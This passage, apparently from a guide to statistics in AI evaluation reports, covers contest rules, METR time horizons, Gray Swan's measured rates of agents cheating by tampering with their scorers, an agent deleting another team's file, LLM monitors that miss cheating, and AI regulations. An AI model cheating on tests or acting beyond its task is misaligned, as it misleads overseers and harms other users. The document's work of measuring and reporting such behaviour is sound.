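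### Contests that require *p* below 0.01

Public contests face the same problem, and their entrants have a reason to exploit luck. In 2026 OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes within ten minutes on eight GPUs. A new record had to lower the loss by at least 0.005 nats (a unit of prediction error), and entrants had to supply enough runs to show this at *p* < 0.01. The rules waived the statistical test for changes that only made the code faster.

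The 0.005-nat margin does more than the *p*-value to keep out useless entries. Among 2,000 entries that changed nothing, a test for any gain at *p* < 0.01 would pass about 20. To pass a test for a gain above 0.005 nats, an entry's average gain has to exceed that margin by an allowance for noise. If single runs had a standard deviation of 0.001 nats and the old record's average were exact, the average gain would have to be 0.0090 nats with three runs, 0.0067 with five and 0.0059 with ten.

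OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants. OpenAI itself reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard, which is a form of fresh-seed confirmation. Most participants used coding agents, and when an entry broke the rules and scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied it. A significance test can't detect this kind of error, because an invalid method can produce the same high score in every run.

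The main track of the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that Prime Intellect's agents entered, rewards the shortest time in which a small model reaches a validation loss of 3.28. The rules as of early 2025, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, require enough runs to show at *p* < 0.01 that the average loss is 3.28 or lower. This requirement prevents someone from claiming a record by stopping early on a lucky run, but it doesn't test whether the new recipe is faster than the old one by more than the timing noise.

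Zanolini and Le note that speedrun entrants decide how many runs to make and which logs to post. Suppose a recipe's true average is exactly 3.28, and an entrant makes 20 runs and posts the best ten. The posted average would be about 0.77 standard deviations better than the true one, and the posted runs would look unusually consistent because the worst ones are missing. The *t* statistic would be about 4, and with ten runs 2.8 is enough for *p* < 0.01. Nothing indicates that anyone has done this, but readers can't rule it out from a *p*-value when the entrant selected the logs.

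In another contest, ECDSA.Fail, entrants did search for lucky scores. The contest scores circuits on test inputs that depend on an arbitrary number in the submission, and 19 of 400 accepted entries had changed only that number. Zanolini and Le recommend drawing the inputs after submission. For noisy contests, they propose fresh runs by honest verifiers and a fee for each attempt, at least as large as the average winnings from luck alone. The fee works like an automatic multiple-testing correction, since an entrant who tries 20 useless changes pays 20 times.

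### When weak evidence is enough

A contest has to protect its leaderboard from false records, but a team choosing its next baseline has to pick something. Suppose the true effects of the changes it considers are spread around zero with standard deviation τ, and the measured difference has a standard error of *s*. If both follow bell curves, choosing the recipe with the higher score is right with probability

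$$P(\text{right})=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{\tau}{s}$$

and the best estimate of the true effect, given a measured difference *d*, is

$$\hat\delta=d\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

The last column below compares the average benefit of choosing by score with the benefit of knowing the true effect every time.

| τ/*s* | Choice is right | Share of the measured difference to believe | Share of the possible benefit obtained |
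|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 58% | 6% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 20% | 45% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 2 | 85% | 80% | 89% |
| 4 | 92% | 94% | 97% |

When the noise is as large as the typical effect, the team picks correctly three times in four and gets 71% of the possible benefit. Few of these comparisons would be significant at the 5% level, so a team that kept its baseline whenever the result was not significant would lose most of that benefit.

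The team's original comparison gave much weaker evidence. B led by 2 points with a standard error of 4.1. If changes of this kind typically move the score by 1 point, the best estimate of B's advantage is 0.1 points, and the chance that B is better is 55%. Choosing B is still sensible if the two recipes cost the same, but choosing at random would do almost as well.

A team can estimate τ from its past ablations. The variance of single-run scores across different recipes is roughly τ² + *s*², so if those scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 points and the seed noise is 0.8, τ is about √(1.21 − 0.64), or 0.75. This calculation leaves out question noise and needs a few dozen recipes to be at all precise.

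The team can bound its expected loss even without knowing τ. If one recipe is truly better by Δ, the chance of picking the worse one is Φ(−Δ/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Ning and colleagues multiply this chance by Δ to get the expected loss. The loss is small when Δ is large, because the team rarely picks the worse recipe, and when Δ is small, because picking the worse recipe makes little difference. It peaks in between, at 0.17*s*. For the team, the peak is 0.7 points, at a true difference of about 3 points.

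False acceptances had little effect on the final gain in the forest-cover experiment. The loop that accepted any higher score made 75 of them in 30 runs and still ended with a real gain of 7.04 points, compared with 7.02 for the method that made none. Each bad edit did little harm, and the next round could replace it.

Acting on weak evidence is riskier when a choice is hard to undo, as when the recipe goes into a full-size training run, or when a mistake would do more harm than missing a gain, as with a change that might weaken safety training. It is also riskier when most changes do harm, as they probably did in AutoScientists. The estimate above assumes an average effect of zero. If the average change instead lowers the score by 1 point and τ equals *s*, a change with a measured gain of 1 point has an expected true gain of zero. If the average effect is zero but B must be truly better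 by *c* points to justify switching, its measured lead should exceed *c*(1 + *s*²/τ²), which is 2*c* when τ equals *s*.

The winning recipe's raw score overstates what the team has gained, because the recipe came out ahead partly by luck, which won't carry over when someone trains it again. If the true effects of the 20 changes in the earlier example instead had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, equal to the seed noise, the best score would be about 2.1 points above the average, but the recipe behind it would be truly better by only about 1.1. Picking that recipe would still be a good decision, but a reported 2-point improvement would be about twice the real gain. The team can correct this by reporting the average of fresh runs on reserved questions. Readers who see only the published winner can't make that correction, because they don't know how many other changes the team tried.

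## Checking the numbers in a published safety or capability report

Suppose the company publishes the team's original result in one sentence, saying that adding mathematics to the training text raised the score from 52% to 54%. Readers see the two percentages but not the results for each question, the team's record of the other changes it tried, or the fact that each score comes from a single training run. If the report also gives the number of questions, readers can calculate the unpaired interval but not the narrower paired one.

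### What readers don't get to see

The table lists information that is often left out when an internal result is published. The sizes in the last column follow from examples in earlier sections, except the 14% for the stopping rule, which is the standard figure for five equally spaced checks.

| Missing information | What the published number still supports | Possible size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
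| Changes the team tried and dropped | The winner scored higher in this test | The best of 20 useless changes leads by 1.9 times the seed noise |
| Number of training runs | A claim about this model, not about the training method | With seed noise of 1.5 points, two runs of one recipe differ by more than 2.1 points a third of the time |
| Score on each question | An unpaired comparison | A standard error of 7.1 points instead of 4.0 |
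| Prompts tried on the test questions | A claim about the chosen prompt | If prompts differ with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best of ten is 3.7 points above their average |
| Rule for when to stop testing | Weaker evidence than the *p*-value suggests | Five checks at the 5% level raise the false-alarm rate to 14% |

Without question-level scores, a reader will usually be too cautious. The other omissions tend to make a result look stronger than it is, because the developer could see the scores while making the unreported choices. For example, a team that tests in batches and stops as soon as its lead is significant has several chances of a false positive, unlike a team that fixed the number of batches beforehand.

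Prompt tuning matters most when a company compares its model with a rival's. If the company picks the best of ten prompts for its own model and uses a standard prompt for the rival's, the 3.7 points count entirely in its own model's favor.

### Five steps for an outside reader

A reader can't recover the missing information but can work out how much the published number supports without it.

1. Write down the claim that rests on the number. It may concern one model under one set-up, a training method, or what models can do outside the test.
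2. Count the independent units behind the number. These may be questions, scenarios, people or networks, and there are often far fewer of them than there are answers or attempts.
3. Recompute the interval from the score and the number of units.
4. Look for repeated runs, and check whether the repeats changed the answers, the prompt or the training seed.
5. Replace the number with the end of the interval that is worse for the claim, and see whether the claim still holds.

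The second step can greatly change the estimated uncertainty. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, includes contests in which people try to make models misbehave. In one set of figures, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.007 percentage points, but this is valid only if attempts by the same person are independent. All 157,308 successes came from 1,179 people, an average of 133 each, so the success rate depends heavily on who took part.

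For the third step, a reader often has an average over units but not the separate results. If each unit's result lies between 0 and 1, the average *s* and the number of units *n* are enough for an upper limit on the standard error:

$$\text{SE}_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n-1}}$$

The standard error reaches its upper limit when every unit scores either 0 or 1. If a conclusion holds even with this standard error, the reader can trust it without the missing results, provided the units are independent.

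The worse end of the interval depends on the claim. It is the upper end if a developer says that a model is too weak to be dangerous, and the lower end if someone cites the same score as proof of rapid progress.

### A time horizon of 12 hours

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts an AI agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes to do the task. To estimate the horizon, METR runs the agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the agent's success to task length.

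METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) includes these figures. Cotra advises against taking the 12 hours literally, despite being a METR staff member. The upper end of the interval is more than 12 times the lower end, a span of 3.6 doublings. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the interval covers about two years of progress.

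METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 12-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for 12 hours.

Another claim is that Opus 4.6 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. The lower end of the new interval is barely above that, and the older estimate also has an interval, so the two published horizons don't show whether the model improved. A paired comparison on the tasks both models attempted would probably give a clearer answer.

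Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, a working week. The estimate of 12 hours is well below that limit, but the upper end of the interval is well above it. The developer could say that its best estimate was below the limit, but not that the test had ruled out a horizon above 40 hours.

The number of runs makes the evidence look larger than it is. METR runs each task six times, about 1,000 runs in all. It reports that among tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks had a 50% success rate, two thirds of the variance was between tasks. By the formula for clustered questions, six runs of one task then give as much information as about 1.4 runs of separate tasks.

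Cotra adds that the suite has few very long tasks, and that the human times for those tasks are more often guesses than measurements. In May 2026 METR put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the range from 5.3 to 66 hours is above 16 hours.

METR's interval also omits uncertainty in the human times. A November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), included it and found that the intervals widened by 14%. Errors that affect all the tasks together caused larger changes. The table applies these changes to the 12-hour estimate, although the percentages describe recent models in general.

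| Possible correction | Effect on the 50% horizon | A 12-hour estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Random error in the human times | About 30% lower, possibly 0% to 60% | About 8 hours (5 to 12) |
| Counting people's failed attempts | 28% to 47% higher | 15 to 18 hours |
| A systematic error as large as the spread between people | Up to 2.3 times higher or lower | 5 to 28 hours |

The estimate in the top row comes from METR's (2026) analysis of its own modeling assumptions, and the other two come from ErnestScribbler. The top two corrections point in opposite directions, so a reader can't simply move the estimate down or up.

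The growth rate is much steadier. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not affect it. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's more skilled experts did the harder tasks, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

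AI time horizons can double at a steady rate even if some doublings are larger advances than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human completion time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

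METR does better than most on the omissions in the first table. It chooses the agent's software and fixes faults on a small development set, then runs a separate test set. It publishes any estimate it is confident in once the model is public, which limits selective reporting, although it doesn't test every model. It also shows 95% intervals, but as Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, the bars on the chart are almost invisible. Someone who copies the chart into a briefing could easily lose them.

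METR's later work has not made the measurement simple. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 capability update, includes robustness checks and time-horizon diagnostics. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Cheating rates from 25 scenarios

Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. In early December 2026 its tracker gave rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in the news report *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

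| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The claim changed slightly between the tracker and the news. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, but 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of one scenario, so the number only makes sense as a share of runs.

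A similar check shows that the number of runs is unclear. Five runs of each of 25 scenarios would make 125 runs, so every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% and Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% are not multiples of 0.8%. Most likely some scenarios have several variants, or Gray Swan left out some runs.

The tracker's front page shows the rates without intervals. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.7 points. Treating 125 runs as independent would give 1.8 points. Averaging over 25 scenarios would give 1.6 points if the model cheated in a fifth of runs in each of five scenarios and never in the others. Readers therefore can't tell from the width alone whether the calculation allowed for differences between scenarios.

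If it did, the model can't have cheated in only one scenario. Cheating in every run of one scenario and in none of the others would also give a rate of about 4%, but the standard error would be 4 points.

The missing details don't change the conclusion that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats more than Claude Opus 5.5 in scenarios like these. With 25 independent scenarios, Gemini's standard error is at most 9.9 points, so its interval is no wider than 43% to 82%. If only the 11 environments are independent and each has equal weight, the lower end falls to about 29%, which is still far above Claude Opus 5.5's upper end of 7.8%.

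The order at the top is much less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates across the 25 scenarios add up to 20%, so its standard error can't exceed 0.8 points. Its 3.3-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is about 1.8 to 2.0 standard errors of the difference, which would be borderline significant if the two models had been picked in advance. The evidence is weaker when readers pick the top pair after seeing the results, because 20 models form 190 possible pairs. All models faced the same scenarios, so a paired analysis might show a clear difference, but readers need the results for each scenario to do one.

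Faisal's headline claim is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents cheat far less than rivals. This is well supported for the comparisons with Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but not for the comparison with Gemini 4 Neon, whose rate is barely outside Claude Opus 5.5's interval even ignoring the uncertainty in Neon's own rate. Claude Opus 5 had a higher rate than Neon, so the ranking doesn't fully separate the models by company.

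In one Gray Swan scenario that Faisal describes, the agent had to free space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. If several scenarios tempt an agent in much the same way, there are effectively fewer than 25 independent units. Outsiders can't judge how similar the scenarios are because Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent models from training on them.

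Mistakes in spotting cheating also affect such rates. The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI, used a language model to label cheating in its own tests. It estimated how many cases this monitor missed and calls its published rates lower-bound estimates. If the monitor catches a share *c* of real cheating and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest runs, the true rate is

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}-f}{c-f}$$

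If a monitor catches 80% of cheating and the observed rate is 5%, the true rate is 6.3% when there are no false alarms, so the published figure is too low. If the monitor also flags 2% of honest runs, the true rate is 3.8%, and the published figure is too high. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, but its published rate is a lower bound only if few remained. False alarms matter even more at rates as low as GPT-6.2 Astra's, because a grader that flagged 1% of honest runs would produce a 1% cheating rate for a model that never cheats.

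### When the units are networks or people

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers tests on a single cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI built it without deliberately planting a way in, to see whether a model could find and exploit one without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison model, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth.

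What these counts support depends on the claim:

| Claim about GPT-6.2 Astra | Independent units | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| It can break into a network like this one unaided | One success is enough | Yes, and 12 successes rule out a fluke |
| It usually succeeds on this network | 12 runs | A success rate of at least 78% (one-sided 95% limit) |
| It usually succeeds on company networks | 1 network | No interval is possible |

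The limit of 78% comes from applying the formula for a clean safety record to successes instead of failures, which gives 0.05<sup>1/12</sup> = 0.78. The limit for GPT-6 Astra is 76% if the reader leaves out the interrupted run and 66% if they count it as a failure. Leaving it out is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the model, but a report should mention the run either way.

In the last row, *n* − 1 is zero, so the standard error can't be calculated. Runs on five other networks would fix this, but a thousand more runs on Zero Energy would not. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the result shows what the models can do without them. Deciding whether to release the models with safeguards requires a separate test of the safeguards.

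A *human uplift trial* compares how far two groups of people get on a task, one with a model's help and the other with ordinary resources such as web search. Developers can use such trials to decide which safeguards a model needs. Suppose a trial has ten people in each group. Those with the model complete 50% of the steps on average and those without it complete 30%, and the standard deviation of individual results is 20 points in each group.

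With 10 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 20-point difference has a standard error of 20 × √(2/10), or 8.9 points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 2.10 standard errors, or about 1 to 39 points. If the developer had decided to add safeguards once a model doubled what people could do, the observed 50% against 30% would fall below that threshold, but the upper end of the interval, 69% against 30%, would exceed it. Grading each person's work on 50 separate steps would not help, since there would still be only 20 people. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points would take just over 30 people per group.

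### An estimate built on redacted evidence

Sometimes a reader can't recompute anything. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information about how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

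The assessment's central estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, reports an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The commentary's opening summary gives only the factor of two. The interval appears later, in a list of conclusions, so it is lost if someone reads or quotes only the opening.

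The lower end of the interval, 1.3, still means progress is faster than before, so the interval supports the claim that progress has accelerated but not the claim that its pace has doubled. METR also judged that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. The interval doesn't apply to that judgment because it covers only the size of the change.

METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to rely on METR's judgment of evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. Another group with the same access could have reached a different estimate, and readers can't tell how different.

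### What audits of published results have found

The most detailed audit is *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). It checks three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. The reports are OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

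At least one report at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and eight were fully met somewhere. That count takes the best example of each criterion from any test in any report. Readers of a single result got much less:

| Report | Most criteria at least partly met for one test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

All three reports included versions of the same virology test. Google DeepMind's was the only one to give labeled confidence intervals for it and the only one to leave out human experts' scores. No report in the audit gave an example question, a full account of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, or a specific result that would have overturned its conclusions.

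A test's format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. When the test's creators later required models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving laboratory problems. The 9-point gap also needs a confidence interval. In an unpaired comparison, it is significant at the 5% level only if the virology test has at least 225 questions.

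Reed and colleagues ran into the same problem. They added human scores to Google DeepMind's chart to show why such scores are useful. In the resulting chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on three others. But on the virology test, the experts took a harder version than the model did. Reed and colleagues note this below the chart, but the comparison still favors the model.

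Their audit required judging what counts as meeting a criterion. Two analysts rated most tests separately, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could object before publication. They picked companies that already published a lot, so the rest of the industry probably did worse. The three reports appeared before STREAM did, so they don't show how companies have reported since. The audit left out human uplift trials, which the first version of STREAM doesn't cover.

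Academic papers often lack the same information. Arawjo cites a review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used any statistical test. A paper that only introduces a new set of questions may not need one, so the share of comparisons that wrongly lacked a test could be lower than 84%. However, the 16% also includes any papers that used the wrong test.

Even when companies show error bars, readers may not know what the bars cover. Arawjo found one Anthropic chart labeled "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Taken literally, this means resampling the model's attempts at each problem while keeping the problems fixed. Such bars leave out the variation that comes from which problems were chosen, so they are too narrow for a claim about performance on similar problems. Readers also can't tell from the label whether the bars show a standard error or a 95% interval.

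Companies have also kept changing how they run the same eval. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic averaged over 5 tries for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6, and 5 again for Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos. It had Opus 4.6 reason before answering, but not Opus 4.5. Google averaged over 10 tries for Gemini 3. OpenAI averaged over 4 for o3-mini and used only 477 of the tasks.

The number of tries is the least troubling of these differences, because averages over 5 and 25 tries estimate the same quantity. Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks and a third of the variance is answer noise. The standard error for a claim about these exact tasks is then 0.5 points with 5 tries and 0.2 with 25. For a claim about similar tasks, it is 1.5 points in both cases. The change matters only if a company kept adding tries until it got the average it wanted.

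Switching on reasoning or leaving out tasks can shift a model's score. If a model solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be from 76% to 81%, depending on how it does on the other 23. Readers who compare that 80% with another company's score on the full set have to allow for this shift, because neither score's error bar includes it.

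## What AI rules and rules on scientific evidence require

The company probably breaks no AI law if it publishes the comparison of 54% against 52% without an error bar. The EU and three US states require the largest developers to disclose something about how they test their models, but none of these laws appears to set a minimum number of questions, require a confidence interval or mention repeated training runs. Official guidance recommends error bars but is voluntary. Some older rules on scientific evidence are stricter, but they bind government agencies and expert witnesses, not AI developers.

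### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them by methods that reflect the state of the art. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety chapter is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives the details. Developers don't have to sign the code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and that the European Commission planned to enforce it for these models from August 2, 2026.

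Appendix 3 commits signatories to evaluations with three properties, which the glossary defines:

| Property | Meaning | Examples of how to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test | Sample size, significance, power, reruns under varied conditions |
| External validity | Results can stand in for the model's behavior outside the test | A record of how the test differs from real use |
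| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give consistent results | Replication by outsiders, or data and code given to the EU's AI Office |

The Code's statistical wording appears only in its glossary, which lists "large enough sample sizes; measuring statistical significance and statistical power" among the ways a developer may show internal validity. Signatories must be rigorous, but the statistical methods listed are optional examples. The Code doesn't define "large enough" or require confidence intervals.

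The list addresses question noise by including sample size, and set-up noise by including the varied reruns. It leaves out the training seed, so it gives no guidance on claims about a training method, such as a claim that new safety training made harmful answers less common.

Uncertainty matters more in the Code's rule on release decisions. Signatories define measurable risk tiers and must leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests. Suppose a developer sets a tier at 50% on a 100-question eval and its model scores 42%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 50%, so the 8-point gap is only just enough to cover chance. With 400 questions, a score of 46% would give about the same limit. The margin must also allow for the possibility that testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, which extra questions don't address. The Code lets the developer choose the size of the margin.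 It also accepts a single word such as "moderate" as a risk estimate, without an interval.

Developers can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that its scores on light benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the earlier model's, "within a negligible margin of error". This wording has at least three readings:

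- If it means "not significantly higher", small tests make the exemption easy to get. With the team's paired standard error of 4.0 points, a model that is truly 5 points more capable would show no significant difference about three times in four.
- If it means a plain comparison of scores, most models that deserve the exemption would fail. An equally capable model would score no higher on all of five independent benchmarks only about 3% of the time, ignoring ties.
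- If it means that the upper end of the interval for the increase must be small, a noisy test counts against the developer.

The third reading fits best because the Code also asks for a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors. But meeting it requires many questions. If two models are equally capable and disagree on 16% of questions, an evaluation needs about 2,500 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the new model is less than 2 points better.

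Before release, signatories send the AI Office a report with all the results relevant to the risk, an account of how they ran and scored each evaluation, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. If a fault affects one answer in ten, five samples have only a 41% chance of including an example, and a 95% chance requires 29 samples. The public is entitled only to a summary of the report, and not in every case.

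### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

| Law | In force | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

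These duties are mandatory, and in California and New York they apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A first violation in New York can bring a fine of up to $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a report by the news site The Paypers.

SB 53 is the most specific about test results. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law sets no statistical standard for these assessments or summaries. A developer could test a model on 30 questions, report that it stayed below the company's threshold, and meet the duty to summarize without giving the number of questions.

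Two other provisions of SB 53 could matter indirectly. Developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards, which could give official guidance on error bars some weight. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Calling a model "below the threshold" when the interval extends well above it might count as misleading, but the law doesn't mention intervals, and a court would have to decide.

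New York's law follows the same approach and has no statistical standard either. The Illinois law doesn't appear to have one, but the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. An auditor can check a developer's reports for 95% intervals and a minimum number of questions if the developer's own framework promises them, but has little to check the numbers against if the framework doesn't mention uncertainty.

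The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. According to Sherri Wang's news article *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026), the White House announced on August 3 that the framework was final but did not disclose the document or the testing metrics. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has any statistical requirements.

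### Official guidance on error bars

The main US guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests. It is separate from NIST AI 800-3, the statistical paper by Keller and colleagues. NIST announced the draft on January 30, 2026, in a notice titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. They are mainly for technical staff at organizations that build, use or test AI systems.

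*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft names two sources of variation that add together, the sampling of answers and the sampling of questions, and warns that the analysis may leave out others, such as prompt format. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question, which would let outsiders run paired comparisons that most published reports do not allow.

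The draft mostly treats the number of tries per question as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times, want the guidance to make repeats a basic requirement and to warn against presenting a single run as proof of reliable ability. They have a good case for agents, because users care whether an agent succeeds at the same task every time. When the goal is an average score and the budget is fixed, adding new questions reduces the error more than repeating the same ones.

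The January draft doesn't seem to have been finalized. Comments closed on March 31, 2026, and an early-December list of news from the responsible NIST center shows no final version. This is weak evidence, because the list doesn't show the January draft either. Meanwhile, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence, announces a draft on human uplift trials, SP 2400-801, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

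Canada gives the most direct advice on confidence intervals. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's department for innovation and industry (ISED), proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". It describes the interval as the range of scores one would expect from a different set of similar questions, so the interval has to include question noise. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. Wilson's formula gives that range, while the normal formula would give 76% to 90%.

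The post is less reliable on comparisons. It suggests there may be no statistical reason to think a model scoring 87 out of 100 is better than one scoring 83, because their intervals overlap. That is probably right for 100 questions, but overlap is a poor general test because it can miss real differences. With 500 questions and the same percentages, the intervals still overlap, at about 80% to 86% and 84% to 90%. But if the second model correctly answers 40 questions that the first got wrong, and gets 20 wrong that the first answered correctly, a paired test gives a *p* of about 0.01.

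ISED also suggests giving different readers different amounts of detail. Evaluators could share dangerous test questions only with governments or other trusted bodies, and tell the public how they built and checked the questions. Publishing a confidence interval reveals nothing dangerous, so secrecy is rarely a good reason to leave it out.

### The international network's best practice

Canada belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies that test AI. Its members also include Australia, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presented the network's first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, on July 23. The document gives non-binding advice to independent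 evaluators.

It recommends reporting results with standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent), running several tries per question and, where possible, using a power calculation to choose the number of questions. It also describes preregistration as best practice, which here means deciding on the experiments and drafting the report before testing the model. Preregistration would address several omissions that make published results look stronger than they are, such as unreported prompts and stopping rules.

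The document covers automated tests of ability that use existing questions, so much of the evidence in safety reports is outside its scope. It leaves out tests of safeguards, human uplift trials and measurements of how a model tends to behave, such as Gray Swan's cheating rates. It also leaves out agent evaluations, though many of its practices apply to them. It doesn't cover how to interpret results either, so an evaluator who follows every step still has no official advice on whether an interval of 40% to 60% supports a claim about a threshold of 50%.

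### Keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final score

The network also advises evaluators to set aside two to five questions for trying things out by hand, use 70–80% to tune prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

The split keeps prompt tuning from inflating the score. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts on the same 100 questions, and any two prompts give different results on 16 of them. The chance variation in each prompt's score then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the best of the ten will score about 4.4 points too high on average. If the evaluator reads the missed questions and rewrites the prompt to fix them, the score can be inflated by much more.

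The price is a wider error bar. Keeping a share *f* of the questions multiplies the standard error by 1/√*f*, which is 1.8 for 30%, 2.0 for 25% and 2.2 for 20%. For a score near 50%:

| Questions in the eval | Standard error with all of them (points) | With 30% | With 20% |
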